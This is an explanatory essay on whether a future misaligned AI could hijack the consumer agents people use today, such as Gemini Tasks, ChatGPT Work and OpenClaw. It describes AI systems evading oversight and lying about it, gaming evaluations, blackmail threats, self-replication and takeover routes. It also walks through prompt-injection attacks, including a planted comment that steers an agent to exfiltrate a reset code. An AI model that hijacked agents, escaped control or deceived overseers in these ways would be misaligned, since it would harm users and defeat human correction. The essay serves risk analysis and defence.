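# Could a future misaligned AI take over the consumer agents people use today?

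## What consumer AI agents are allowed to do

A consumer AI agent is a program that acts for a private person through that person's accounts and devices. It is built around a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A chatbot can answer a question about flights, but an agent can also book one because its owner has given it access to a mailbox, a browser and perhaps a payment card.

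Agents of this kind became mass-market products in 2026. Google launched Gemini Spark in May and renamed it Tasks in October (Steele, 2026, *Gemini can now handle task requests for free, including calls to businesses*). On 17 November, Google made Tasks free in six countries (Woodward, 2026, *Put Gemini to work for you*, Google's blog). OpenAI sells a rival product, ChatGPT Work. A third agent, OpenClaw, is free software that people install on their own computers.

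The obvious worry about such access is that thieves could use it. A more distant worry is that a later, more capable model with its own goals could use it too. Judging either worry requires knowing what the access consists of.

### One request, step by step

Suppose an airline writes to tell a traveller that their Thursday flight is cancelled. The traveller asks an agent to find another flight the same day, pay any difference in fare and tell the hotel to expect a late arrival. The agent needs four permissions to complete this routine task.

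The agent starts with the mailbox, because the booking reference and the airline's terms are in the email. In ChatGPT, the owner will already have connected the mail account by signing in to it, reviewing the permissions the app requests and approving them, according to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*. The mail provider then issues an access token, a digital key that lets software use the account without the password, often under a shared standard called OAuth. This usually gives the agent access to the whole mailbox, even when the owner only wants it to find one message.

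*Agentic Email* (2026), a post on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, points out that many services reset forgotten passwords by email. So an agent that can read mail could in principle let somebody into accounts that the owner never connected to it.

The agent then needs the airline's website, where only a logged-in customer can change the booking. Gemini signs in with passwords that the owner has stored (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*). ChatGPT Work uses a browser on a remote computer, and it pauses at the login page while the owner types the password into a form that the model cannot see (OpenAI, *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*). OpenAI does not store the password, but it does store cookies, the small files by which a website recognises a customer who has already logged in (MacStories, *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*).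 The website treats any browser that presents the cookie as the customer, so for practical purposes the cookie is another access token.

For payments, Google works with the card companies on substitute numbers to use in place of the real card number, and the owner can set a hard spending cap in advance, according to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026). OpenAI relies mainly on the owner's approval, and has designed ChatGPT to ask the owner before it confirms a booking or makes a payment.

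To send the note to the hotel, the agent needs the fourth permission, sending mail, which also lets it write to strangers in its owner's name. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists sending an email, making a purchase and deleting a file as actions that may need extra review. The owner has partial control over how much review takes place. On the strictest setting, ChatGPT asks every time. The loosest setting allows all supported actions without another prompt. OpenAI offers it only for some apps and accounts, and labels it as carrying elevated risk.

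The errand might take ten minutes, but the permissions last longer. They are standing permissions, which the owner grants once and which stay valid until they expire or someone revokes them. The airline login stays in OpenAI's cloud browser for later tasks until the session expires, and the mail connection lasts until the owner disconnects it (how long such access lasts varies a good deal between services). OpenAI notes that the approval setting controls only when ChatGPT asks before using access the app already has, so tightening it does not end that access.

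The owner also does not have to be present. Eligible users can create a task in ChatGPT Work that starts whenever a new Gmail message arrives, so an email from a stranger is enough to start the agent. The task still pauses at any action that requires approval.

Vendors have widened these permissions quickly. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work on 9 July 2026 (Revell, 2026, *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Work to automate workplace tasks as AI race intensifies*). The July version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* ruled out signing in and paying, and a task that reached either step stopped. Sign-in arrived on 25 August, less than seven weeks after the launch, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*.

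### Who holds the tokens and who chooses the model

Tasks in Gemini is a hosted agent, which runs on the vendor's servers. Google holds the owner's credentials, and in many cases it already did, because Tasks uses the mail, passwords, files and cards in the owner's existing Google account. Google also chooses the model, and it runs the free version on Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which was new in November. ChatGPT Work is also hosted. Its saved sessions are on a computer at OpenAI, and at launch it ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A hosted agent may let its owner choose between models, but the vendor decides which models to offer and when to retire them.

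Users grant permissions to a product, whichever model it runs. Under OAuth, a mail provider issues the token to a registered application, and the standard has no field for the model that application uses. A vendor can therefore switch the agent to a new model under an existing permission, and nothing in the token requires the account owner to approve the change. The vendor can also repair or withdraw the agent for everyone at once. OpenAI has already withdrawn ChatGPT agent, and its *ChatGPT agent* page now directs users to ChatGPT Work.

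A self-hosted agent runs on the user's own machine or on a rented server. OpenClaw, which the developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025, made the idea popular. It was earlier called WhatsApp Relay, Clawdbot and then Moltbot. *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, dates its rise to late January 2026, when a post on the technology forum Hacker News drew attention to it. According to the article, installations ran into the millions within days, and Mac Mini computers sold out as hobbyists looked for a separate machine to run an agent around the clock. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a discussion site where the agents post to each other.

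The security news site Krebs on Security (2026) observed that OpenClaw is most useful with complete access to its owner's digital life, and that it acts on its own initiative while other assistants wait for a command. Its developer, who was more cautious than many of its users, said that most people without technical skills should not install it, according to Tech Brew's *The AI agent craze is molting into a security nightmare*.

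The OpenClaw Foundation, an independent non-profit, now develops the software, and OpenClaw advertises that no AI laboratory owns it. The user installs a program called the Gateway, which links chat apps such as WhatsApp to the agent, and picks a model from any supplier. The access tokens stay on the user's machine, in folders listed in OpenClaw's security guidance.

Self-hosting an agent keeps the user's access tokens on their own machine, but the model may still run elsewhere. The standard installation asks for a key to a provider's model, and unless the user runs a model locally, that model runs on the provider's servers. All of the agent's decisions may then come from a model that the provider can replace.

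There is also less supervision. By default, OpenClaw does not run the agent in a sandbox (a closed-off environment that limits what a program can reach) or ask the owner to approve commands. OpenClaw discloses this and describes the default product as a trusted assistant for a single operator. Some other defaults are stricter. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, a stranger who writes to the agent on most chat channels gets a pairing code instead of an answer, though an agent with permission to send messages can send them across all its owner's conversations and services. By default, an installation contacts the Foundation only to check for new versions, so the Foundation has no obvious way to stop copies already running.

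### Why reading and acting are a bad combination

Ordinary software keeps its instructions separate from the data it handles. A mail program can display messages about deleting files without deleting any, because its instructions are in its code and the messages are only data. If an attacker finds a way to turn data into instructions, programmers treat that as a bug and can usually fix it.

A language model receives the owner's request, the developer's rules and the airline's email as one run of text, with no partition between them, and uses all of it to decide what to do next. If somebody has written an instruction into the email, or into a web page that the agent opens while comparing fares, the model may wrongly follow it. This is called prompt injection. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* warns that such text may be invisible to the owner and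 could lead an agent to place an order without confirmation or change a delivery address. In an example from OpenAI's notes on the discontinued ChatGPT agent, the owner asks for a restaurant that suits a group's calendar, and a malicious comment on a website directs the agent to fetch a password-reset code from the owner's mail and pass it to an outsider.

An agent is hijacked when it follows someone other than its owner while keeping the owner's permissions. The hijacker can then send requests to the owner's airline or bank without stealing a password. Each request comes from the usual software with a valid token, so it looks much like one the owner wanted.

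OpenClaw warns that an agent is exposed to prompt injection even if it takes messages only from its owner, because the danger lies in the content it reads. Its guidance states that "prompt injection is not solved". Developers have partial defences. OpenClaw marks outside text with explicit boundaries before the model sees it, and recommends the strongest current models, which resist manipulation better than small or old ones. But a model can still misjudge marked text, and the same guidance describes written rules for the model as soft guidance only. Hard limits, such as blocked tools, approvals or a sandbox, have to come from outside the model. OpenClaw closes reports of prompt injection without action unless the reporter shows that the attack also got past one of those limits. This is a defensible way to run a software project, but it means accepting that the model will sometimes follow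 instructions in a stranger's text.

An agent can leak private data if it has access to that data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate with the outside, a combination the software developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". The flight errand needs all three, since the agent searches a private mailbox, reads web pages by unknown authors and writes to a hotel. *Agentic Email* describes one person's safer setup, in which the agent can read mail but can't send it or reach the internet, and leaves its drafts in a plain text file for a human to check. These restrictions make the agent much safer, but they would also have prevented it from rebooking the flight.

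Approval prompts are the usual compromise. An owner who checks the amount and payee before each payment will stop many hijackings at the last step, but only if the owner reads the prompts carefully and hasn't switched them off. OpenAI says its safeguards do not eliminate every risk.

### The question

So far the hijacker has been a person. In the future, a developer might train a model that is more capable than today's and misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Could that model become the hijacker and use the permissions people have already granted to their consumer agents? If so, would those permissions increase the likelihood of loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably correct, limit or stop an AI system?

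A vendor might give the misaligned model these permissions by installing it, in good faith, as the next model behind a hosted agent. Or the model might hijack agents that run on other models. One hijacked mailbox would hardly matter to anyone but its owner, so the model would need to hijack many agents. Attackers have long used botnets and worms to reach many victims. A botnet is a large set of compromised devices that one operator directs remotely. A worm is malicious software that copies itself from one victim to the next. Among AI agents, a worm could consist only of text, which each hijacked agent sends to others.

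Hijacking many agents would not by itself amount to a loss of control. Criminals who emptied bank accounts through a million hijacked agents would do enormous damage, but banks could freeze payments and vendors could revoke tokens while the police looked for the culprits. Control would be lost only if such responses failed or came too late. It is much easier to establish whether consumer agents have ordinary security weaknesses than to determine whether those weaknesses make loss of control more likely.

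Security agencies use the term "pre-positioned access" for cases where state hackers plant a way into a network, such as a power company's, and leave it unused until a crisis. Consumer agents similarly have access in place before anyone uses it for harm, although nobody has to have planned it. The traveller granted the permissions to change a flight and has not taken them back.

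## The argument that a later model could take over today's agents

Six conditions would have to hold before access like the traveller's contributed to a loss of control. Different kinds of evidence bear on each.

| Condition | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|
| Many agents hold broad permissions | Counts of agents in use, and of what each can read, send and spend |
| The permissions last | Token lifetimes, and how often owners or vendors revoke access |
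| A later model is misaligned and capable | Tests of what models can do and of what they do unasked; incidents outside the laboratory |
| The model can gain direction of the agents | Hijacking experiments, and the record of criminals who have tried it |
| Nobody stops it in time | How quickly defenders have found and shut down botnets, worms and misbehaving agents |
| The combined access gives it power it would otherwise lack | Comparisons of the same model with and without the access or, failing that, expert judgement |

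Anyone with the right data could work out today how many agents hold broad permissions and how long those permissions last, but whether a later model will be misaligned is a forecast. The argument also depends on how the model's own power compares with what the agents would add, which is easy to overlook. The model must be capable enough to coordinate a million mailboxes, but not so powerful that it would gain little from them. A model that could already shut down a power grid by itself would be too powerful for the argument to apply.

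All six conditions must hold, so the probability of the outcome is the product of six probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold. If each is 90%, the product is 53%, and if each is 50%, it is under 2%. This estimate is easy to get wrong because the conditions are connected. A model good enough to hijack agents in large numbers would probably also be good at avoiding detection, which would make a timely rescue less likely. The model also has several possible ways to gain control of the agents and needs only one to work.

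### Access first, misalignment later

The argument is that agents accumulate access while the models running them are too weak or too well behaved to abuse it, and a different model later inherits that access. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) make this argument in general terms in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. They work at Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their users.

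Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has enough access, permissions and capability to cause a loss of control, or could get them without further help from people. They compare it to a bomb that has its explosives and wiring in place and lacks only a spark. People can create this state by granting access to a system they have misjudged, or because their competitors are granting it. A system can also create it by exploiting weaknesses to reach resources nobody meant it to have. The spark is either misalignment or what they call a pure malfunction, a fault in a system that has no unintended goal. They expect society to reach this state eventually, because the economic reward for granting permissions will grow as systems improve and will gradually overcome people's initial caution.

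They conclude that unless the probability of a spark is zero, "every deployment is a roll of the dice", and they find it implausible that society would never face a loss of control. That doesn't quite follow, because repeated rolls make an outcome nearly certain only if the chance on each roll stays above some minimum above zero. If each deployment had a one in a thousand chance of disaster, a thousand independent deployments would have a 63% chance of at least one. But if better safeguards halved the chance with each new deployment, the total chance would never exceed two in a thousand, however many deployments followed.

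The argument also depends partly on its definition. A society counts as vulnerable only if a system's access is already enough to cause a loss of control, so the argument cannot show that any particular set of permissions is enough. Stix and colleagues name critical infrastructure, the military and AI research as the high-stakes settings, which are very different from a traveller's mailbox. They do not estimate how likely any of this is.

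Still, this is the pre-positioning argument, and most other writers supply only parts of it. Some describe the model that would be dangerous, and others describe how hijacking works or how agents might spread. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes close when it advises policymakers that current systems pose no immediate risk of loss of control, but that decisions made now, including any rules on access and permissions, will shape whether future systems do. None of these works applies the whole argument to consumer agents.

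### What kind of model it would have to be

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published that report in February with guidance from more than 100 experts. They define loss of control as when AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For that to happen, a system would need enough capability, a tendency to use it harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity.

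The capabilities they list would let a model act on long plans, deceive and persuade people, infer what people believe, recognise its own situation, evade oversight, and copy itself. Experts do not agree on which combination would be enough. By February, models had shown simple forms of several of these abilities in the laboratory. Some had disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. But agents still lost track of long tasks and could not reliably complete key steps of copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks required to rent computing power.

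That part of the account quickly became outdated. In August, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 467* that researchers had built a prototype virus that uses open-weight models, which anyone can download, to break into computers. The virus then runs the models on the victims' hardware.

A capable model is dangerous in this way only if it also tends to undermine control. Bengio and colleagues describe how training can produce a goal that nobody chose. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned to reach that location rather than collect the coin, and nobody could have distinguished the two goals during training. Developers look for more harmful unintended goals before they release a model, but models now regularly recognise evaluation prompts as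 tests, so finding none is weaker evidence of safety than it once was.

Misalignment might also appear only after release. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes a model that starts with largely benign motives, adopts a dangerous goal during a rare, ambitious task, and passes it to other copies through shared files or messages. Long-term goals are prone to spread this way because a copy that holds one has a reason to recruit others. An earlier Redwood post, *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, applied the idea to AI systems with long-term memory and called the risk speculative. The later post still rates it as quite unlikely with current models. Both posts are about models used inside AI companies, but many consumer agents also keep notes between tasks.

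Agents built to find software flaws have recently broken into systems, and researchers cited in Scientific American disagree about what this shows about how agents tend to behave. Mitchell, one of the experts the magazine interviewed, thinks the agents did what people asked, and that the more immediate danger is people giving capable agents the tools and access to do harm. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, points out that the agents repeatedly took routes their operators had not authorised when those routes looked useful. If Mitchell is right, broad permissions are a problem even if no model ever becomes misaligned, though a person would probably be responsible for the harm.

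Policy researchers call the most dangerous kind of outside model a "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent". This hypothetical system could run a hacking campaign for weeks or months without human direction. To qualify, it must be able to carry out an operation that would otherwise take about ten experienced hackers several months and up to $1 million. States and criminals would want to use such a system as a tool. A more unusual claim is that it could itself become a threat actor, a term security analysts normally reserve for criminal gangs and intelligence services.

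That could happen if its operators lost control of it because it was misaligned, an adversary sabotaged it, or several agents interacted in ways nobody foresaw. To survive on its own, the system would have to run its own computers, coordinate its copies, pay its costs, evade shutdown and adapt to new defences. The researchers think the first such systems would probably not manage all of this.

They estimate when such systems could exist by simple extrapolation. Their threshold is a model that succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person a working month, or about 192 hours. A model released in December 2025 succeeded half the time on software tasks that take about six and a half hours. If that length doubles every seven months, it will reach 192 hours after 4.9 doublings, in late 2028. For hacking tasks, the length was 1 hour 20 minutes in mid-2025 and doubled every eight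 months, a pace that would reach 192 hours in the second quarter of 2030. They offer these dates as a sketch, and the dates would shift if the pace of progress changed.

A system like this might well make use of hijacked consumer agents, but the case for its being dangerous does not depend on them.

### Four routes to the agents

Suppose that a capable, misaligned model exists. There are four ways it could come to direct consumer agents, and they presuppose quite different things.

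The simplest takeover needs no break-in, because when a vendor replaces the model behind a hosted agent, the new model inherits the old one's permissions. A misaligned model could gain control this way only if the vendor's tests missed the misalignment or it arose after testing. The model would need to be good at concealment, though not at hacking. Each running copy handles one owner's errands, so the copies would have to work towards the same goal without communicating, or communicate without the vendor noticing. The vendor also controls the computers they run on and could restore the old model for everyone at once.

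Standing permissions carry over to a new model without giving owners a chance to refuse, but this matters less than one might think. If every permission lapsed on the day of the upgrade, the vendor would ask owners to renew, and most would presumably agree, since nobody would yet have a reason to distrust the new model.

An outside model could instead use prompt injection to hijack agents that run on other models. Its requests would then pass the access checks, as a human hijacker's do, and could reach well beyond the agent's task. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), which covers agents on research supercomputers, describes a scientist who works on three projects and so gives the agent access to the data from all three.

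*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the stakes of hijacking will probably grow as agents become more capable and people use them for more safety-critical work. It discusses hijacking by people, but a model that can write emails and web pages could plant the same kind of text.

Hijacking would require prompt injection to still work when the misaligned model arrives. Permissions granted today may still be in place then, but the vendor will probably have replaced the agent's model several times, perhaps with models that are much harder to fool. Self-hosted agents that nobody maintains are an exception.

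The hijacker also needs somewhere to run and a way to send its text. It could have escaped from its developer, or a person could be running it on purpose. It could also be the model that legitimately powers another vendor's consumer agent, with permission to send email. Then a company that upgraded its agent to a misaligned model could endanger its competitors' customers.

A model that stole a valid token could read the mailbox directly, without having to trick an agent into doing it. It would need an ordinary break-in, either at a vendor that holds tokens for many people or on many private machines that hold a few each. The tokens would also have to be still valid and work from somewhere else. Unlike a hijacked agent's requests, the thief's would not come from the usual software on the usual computer, so a careful mail provider might notice them. Revoking the token would then end the access,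 whereas a hijacking may leave no sign that anything needs revoking.

Finally, the model might persuade other agents to cooperate. Unlike a hijacked agent, which mistakes a stranger's text for an instruction it should follow, a persuaded agent may simply accept another agent's argument. *Mind Viruses* (2026) studies goals and ideas that spread between AI agents through this kind of open argument. Some agents then write them into files, so they survive when the agents' working memory is cleared. The spread failed among agents that had been explicitly warned about self-propagating ideas. Persuasion therefore depends on agents that are in regular contact with each other, that nobody has warned, and whose training leaves them open to the proposal. A warning is very easy to add, although a more capable persuader might find a way around it.

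The routes differ in which standing permissions they can exploit. A replacement model gets only the permissions its own vendor's customers have granted. A model that hijacks or persuades other agents can reach any agent that reads outside text, whoever made it. A model that steals tokens can get into only the accounts whose tokens it finds. The routes also require different abilities on Bengio and colleagues' list, so a poor score on a hacking test is weak evidence of whether a model could get through a vendor's checks before release.

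### An agent small enough to copy

A model would have less need to take over other people's agents if an agent could copy itself. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that agents running on OpenClaw and similar software could do this. It describes a form of rogue replication, in which an AI agent copies itself onto computers it isn't authorised to use and keeps running there.

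Earlier worries were largely about a model copying its own weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. A large model's weights take up about a terabyte, by the post's estimate, and some developers have begun to guard against their theft. But the text that distinguishes one OpenClaw agent from another is only about 50 KB, roughly twenty million times smaller. The rest of the agent is free software and a model that a copy can use over the internet, as the original did.

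In the post's harmless example, an owner tells her agent to copy itself and goes to bed, and the agent sets up a server through an account she has already given it. Standing permissions like this one mean a first copy can run at the owner's expense. Later copies would have to earn money, steal it or ask for it.

The post calls such agents an unlikely existential threat and compares them to computer viruses, which cost a lot of money and damage trust without endangering civilisation. Its main concern is that agents could evolve. Agents can edit the text that defines them, so copies will differ, and those best at spreading will become the most common, whether or not anyone intended it. In the discussion below the post, the author put the chance of serious harm from this during 2026 at under 20%, excluding scams that people start.

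Several readers thought the danger was further off than that. One, who was running an OpenClaw agent for research, objected that an effective agent needs an expensive leading model, and that small-scale cryptocurrency theft probably doesn't offer enough easy money to support a growing population of agents. The reader's own agent was also passive and kept asking permission, and the reader thought a leading model would refuse to sustain itself by crime even if its owner told it to. This second objection is about what models are inclined to do, so it is just as relevant to the takeover argument.

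The same reader expected the situation to change within six to nine months, once open-weight models caught up with the leading models of the day, because people can strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. The prototype that Clark reported in August ran on open-weight models, which suggests that the warning was reasonable, though researchers built that system deliberately.

Another reader doubted that agents could get past the checks websites use to block bots. They thought early attempts would fail visibly, which would give defenders time to learn. A third reader wrote that they had never seen a model decide, unprompted, that it needed to buy something for itself.

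Others thought the post was too calm about the risk. No single supplier can cut off an agent that can switch between model providers or fall back on a model running on its own machine, and one reader argued that evolution would then make a coordinated shutdown very hard. The author agreed that a diverse population would be much harder to stop, but pointed out that many lineages die out. Another reply compared half-hearted countermeasures to an unfinished course of antibiotics, which leaves the most resistant bacteria to multiply.

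Readers also disagreed about whether an outbreak might be useful. One hoped that clumsy replicators would alarm the public while the stakes were still low. Another replied that people would not take the warning seriously if they learned that somebody had chosen not to build defences.

The author later credited earlier work for the idea. RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, already included agents that copy themselves while relying on someone else's model.

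*Personality Self-Replicators* is about agents that replicate, and its concern is with copies that no human controls. It shows that a self-hosted agent can keep running after its owner stops paying attention to it, and that the provider of the underlying model may be the only party able to shut it down. It does not argue that a later model would take over other people's agents.

### Who could stop it

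The post considers four ways to shut down a runaway agent. Hosting companies can close its server, model providers can refuse to serve it, financial firms can cut off its money, and security researchers can find flaws in its software. Each works well in the easy case but poorly against an agent that uses a downloaded model and computers scattered among many owners.

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) also focus on model providers in *Signals in the Noise*. After interviewing 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, open-source investigation and AI safety, they concluded that an AI system outside human control can be detected most reliably in the traffic to the few cloud providers that run the leading models. An agent has to send each step of its reasoning through one of these providers. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that model providers have far more influence over misuse than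 the businesses that deploy agents, since providers decide when to release new capabilities and who may use them.

This would help against a hijacker that rents its model from a provider, but much less against one that runs on downloaded or stolen weights. If a vendor has itself installed the misaligned model, the company best placed to report the problem has already tested the model and decided to trust it.

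Bollinger and colleagues think the more likely near-term problem is a legitimately deployed agent that exceeds its intended limits without ever escaping. People at the institution that deployed it check it less and less as it proves useful. Current systems already have the capabilities this requires. A consumer who has stopped reading approval prompts is in much the same position as such an institution, but has no compliance department. The detection methods in *Signals in the Noise* had not been tested on a real loss-of-control incident, because nobody had confirmed one.

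Responding would be harder still where agents belonging to different people deal with each other directly. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) find that when agents meet on the open internet, the necessary controls are beyond any one organisation's reach and depend on shared infrastructure and collective action. They assume that an organisation governs at least one of the agents, so they do not directly analyse dealings between two consumers' agents, where there may be no security team on either side.

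### What the combined access would add

Bengio and colleagues judge a deployment environment by how critical the connected systems are, what channels the AI system can act through, and what it has permission to do. Consumer agents can act through many channels and have broad permissions, but the systems they connect to are mostly not critical. Few personal email accounts give access to a power grid, for example, although some belong to people who work at power companies, banks and AI laboratories.

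Fortune (2026) illustrates how access to a person's accounts could make an AI more dangerous to them. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened to blackmail and expose Seth Lazar, a professor at the Australian National University. Most people were not very worried, because they knew it couldn't carry out the threat. An agent with access to someone's email and accounts could. But blackmailing even a great many people would not by itself make AI systems impossible to correct or stop.

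The argument doesn't explain how small permissions add up. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which none of five agents alone can defeat an order to stop a program, but 10 of the 31 possible groupings can. Those agents have different permissions over the same infrastructure, and each supplies something the others lack. Consumer agents mostly duplicate each other's permissions. Controlling a million of them would let a model make small payments from many accounts, message people from accounts they trust and, where agents are self-hosted, run on a large number of machines. It would not give the model authority over anything that none of the owners could access.

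Whether a takeover on that scale could count as a loss of control depends partly on the definition. Stix and colleagues call a loss of control "bounded" if it causes great damage and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. A takeover that vendors needed months to clear up might qualify. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which regaining control would have to be extremely costly or impossible. A model that could cause a loss of control that severe with the help of consumer agents might also be able to get money, computing power and influence in other ways. If so, the agents would save it time without giving it power it would otherwise lack.

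## Counts of deployed and exposed agents

The takeover argument depends on a great many agents having broad permissions. A vendor's total user count is a poor guide to how many people have connected a mailbox or allowed payments, because it includes people who only chat with a product such as ChatGPT and have given it no access to take over.

Vendors can count the people who use their agents exactly, but outsiders have little means of checking. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) set out to document the most widely used agents, but had to rely on rough signs of popularity and importance. A product could qualify through 10,000 web searches, 20,000 stars (bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or the developer's place in one of several safety and transparency schemes. None of these is a count of users, and search figures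 can miss an agent built into a larger product. The index also cites a mid-2025 McKinsey survey in which 62% of 1,993 companies were at least experimenting with agents, but the survey covers businesses rather than consumers, and experimenting can involve very little use.

Self-hosted agents are easier to count from outside, though only some of them, and the best-documented counts are of OpenClaw.

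### What an internet scan can find

A computer on the internet has a numerical address, and each service it offers answers on a numbered port. To scan the internet, researchers send a short request to one address and port after another. When a machine answers, they request the page a browser would receive and store the reply. They can then search the stored replies for features that identify a particular program. They usually identify OpenClaw by its control panel, the web page from which an owner runs the agent. Researchers don't need to log in or break in to do this. Shadowserver, a non-profit that runs such scans to warn network owners, states that it exploits no vulnerabilities.

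Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* describes two scans by the security company Bitsight. The company's general scan checks hundreds of ports on every address, so it is slow and found only about 350 OpenClaw instances on 27 January. A narrower scan checked only OpenClaw's usual port, covered the whole internet in a few hours and could run every day. The narrower scan gave a much better picture of any one day, but it would have missed agents on other ports.

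Neither scan would find an agent whose owner had kept the default settings. According to Censys's *OpenClaw in the Wild*, OpenClaw by default accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, and its documentation recommends an encrypted tunnel for connecting from elsewhere. Most agents that scans find belong to people who put the panel on a public address to reach them from anywhere. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) reports instead that the panel is open to every network by default. Cruz's account of the installation fits Censys's version better. The owner picks the setting from a menu, and two error messages then discourage anyone who tries to use the panel from outside.

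Exposed panels are only part of all installations, and the scans don't show how large a part. The 85,478 panels that Censys counted in April would imply about 850,000 installations if one in ten were exposed, or about 8.5 million if one in a hundred were.

Popularity figures don't establish how many agents are deployed. OpenClaw's developer announced 2 million visitors in a single week, but a visitor hasn't necessarily installed anything. Sign-up figures can also mislead. Cyera's *The OpenClaw Security Saga* (2026) describes how a researcher found that the database of Moltbook, a discussion site for agents, was open to the public and held 1.5 million access tokens but only 35,000 email addresses. If each address belonged to one owner, there were more than forty tokens per person.

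### The OpenClaw counts

Security companies began publishing counts within days of OpenClaw suddenly becoming popular. Censys began in 2015 as a way for researchers to study internet devices (Durumeric, Clark and colleagues, 2025, *Censys*), and it has the longest series of counts. Its latest figures come from an annual report that Pogorelec (2026, *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds*) and Sabin (2026, *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*) covered in October.

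SecurityScorecard, a firm that rates companies' security, produced the February figures in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* and in *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*. Two other people searched Censys's data themselves in March. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*, a blog post by CyberDesserts (2026), reports one search. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks ran the other live during a press interview, which Claw Times summarised.

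| Date in 2026 | Source | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Censys, in Pogorelec | 2 | Control panels, six days after the first release that had one |
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | Panels titled with either of two earlier names |
| Early February | Cyera | 24,478 | Servers listed by the search engine Shodan, most of them not online |
| 27 January to 8 February | Cruz | Over 30,000 | Distinct instances over 13 days, on one port |
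| February | Infosecurity Magazine | 40,214 | Instances, on 28,663 addresses |
| February | *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed* | Over 135,000 | SecurityScorecard's rising total |
| Late March | Claw Times | Almost 500,000 | Maor's live search of Censys |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts | 63,070 | Censys data, limited to four ports |
| 7 April | Censys, in Pogorelec | 85,478 | Control panels |
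| Reported in October, probably for July | Censys, in Sabin | Over 54,000 | Control panels |

Some of the difference between the counts is real change, since the software was spreading very quickly in January. But Maor's and CyberDesserts' figures come from the same company's data within days of each other, and Maor's is about eight times as large. Maor said the number had been 230,000 a week before. It is hard to believe that a quarter of a million agents appeared in a week and that most of them had gone by 31 March. Maor's figure much more likely came from a looser search term.

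Counts of exposed agents depend heavily on the search terms, even when researchers are careful. Censys's January search looked for panels titled Clawdbot or Moltbot, so it would have missed any already titled OpenClaw, a name Bitsight first saw on 30 January. CyberDesserts warns that a search for programs that announce their own name can return a thousandth as many results as a search for subtler signs on the same day.

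Bitsight's 30,000 is a cumulative count, so an owner who tried OpenClaw for one afternoon counts as much as one who ran it for the whole period. A server that changed address during that time could be counted twice. SecurityScorecard's data has 1.4 instances per address, and it is unclear whether the extra instances are separate agents or the same agent answering in more than one place.

Some machines that answer a scan are decoys, known as honeypots, which researchers set up to imitate real software and attract attackers. Cruz quotes a team whose decoy on OpenClaw's usual port drew its first probes within minutes. A good decoy answers a scanner just as a real agent would, so it ends up in the count. In August, Censys (2026) corrected for false positives in a different count, of industrial control systems, by removing machines that a closer look suggested were not real ones. Its total for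 all exposed AI software also fell, from over 294,000 addresses in a preview to 267,915 in the final report, though decoys may not be the reason.

Unreliable figures spread easily. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that classifies AI agents, repeats the figure of 500,000. The highest count, 605,904, comes from fanweixiao's *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard*, a page that also promotes a commercial service for running agents securely. In January, a map said to show OpenClaw's global spread was popular for a few days before people discovered that it showed terrorist incidents between 1970 and 2015.

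Censys's figures are probably the best guide because one company collected them all. From the spring of 2026 onwards, they show between about 50,000 and 90,000 exposed panels. Censys's count roughly quadrupled between 31 January and 7 April, which casts doubt on CyberDesserts' conclusion that exposure fell by 53% between February and the end of March. CyberDesserts reached that conclusion by comparing SecurityScorecard's figure of 135,000 with a Censys search. The later drop, from 85,478 to about 54,000, is more believable. But as CyberDesserts points out, an owner who closes the panel to the internet drops out of the count without changing what the agent is allowed to do.

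### Exposed, vulnerable and taken over

An agent is exposed if strangers can load its control panel. It is vulnerable if a software flaw or a missing or weak password would let a stranger get past the panel. It has been taken over only if someone has actually got past it. Scans measure exposure well and vulnerability roughly, but they can hardly measure takeover.

Most of the panels that Censys found in January still required a token for any action. That gives some protection, but Bitsight found on its own installation that OpenClaw accepted a single letter as a password. Versions released before the final name change could run with no password, and Bitsight saw the number of Moltbot installations rise even after OpenClaw had replaced Moltbot.

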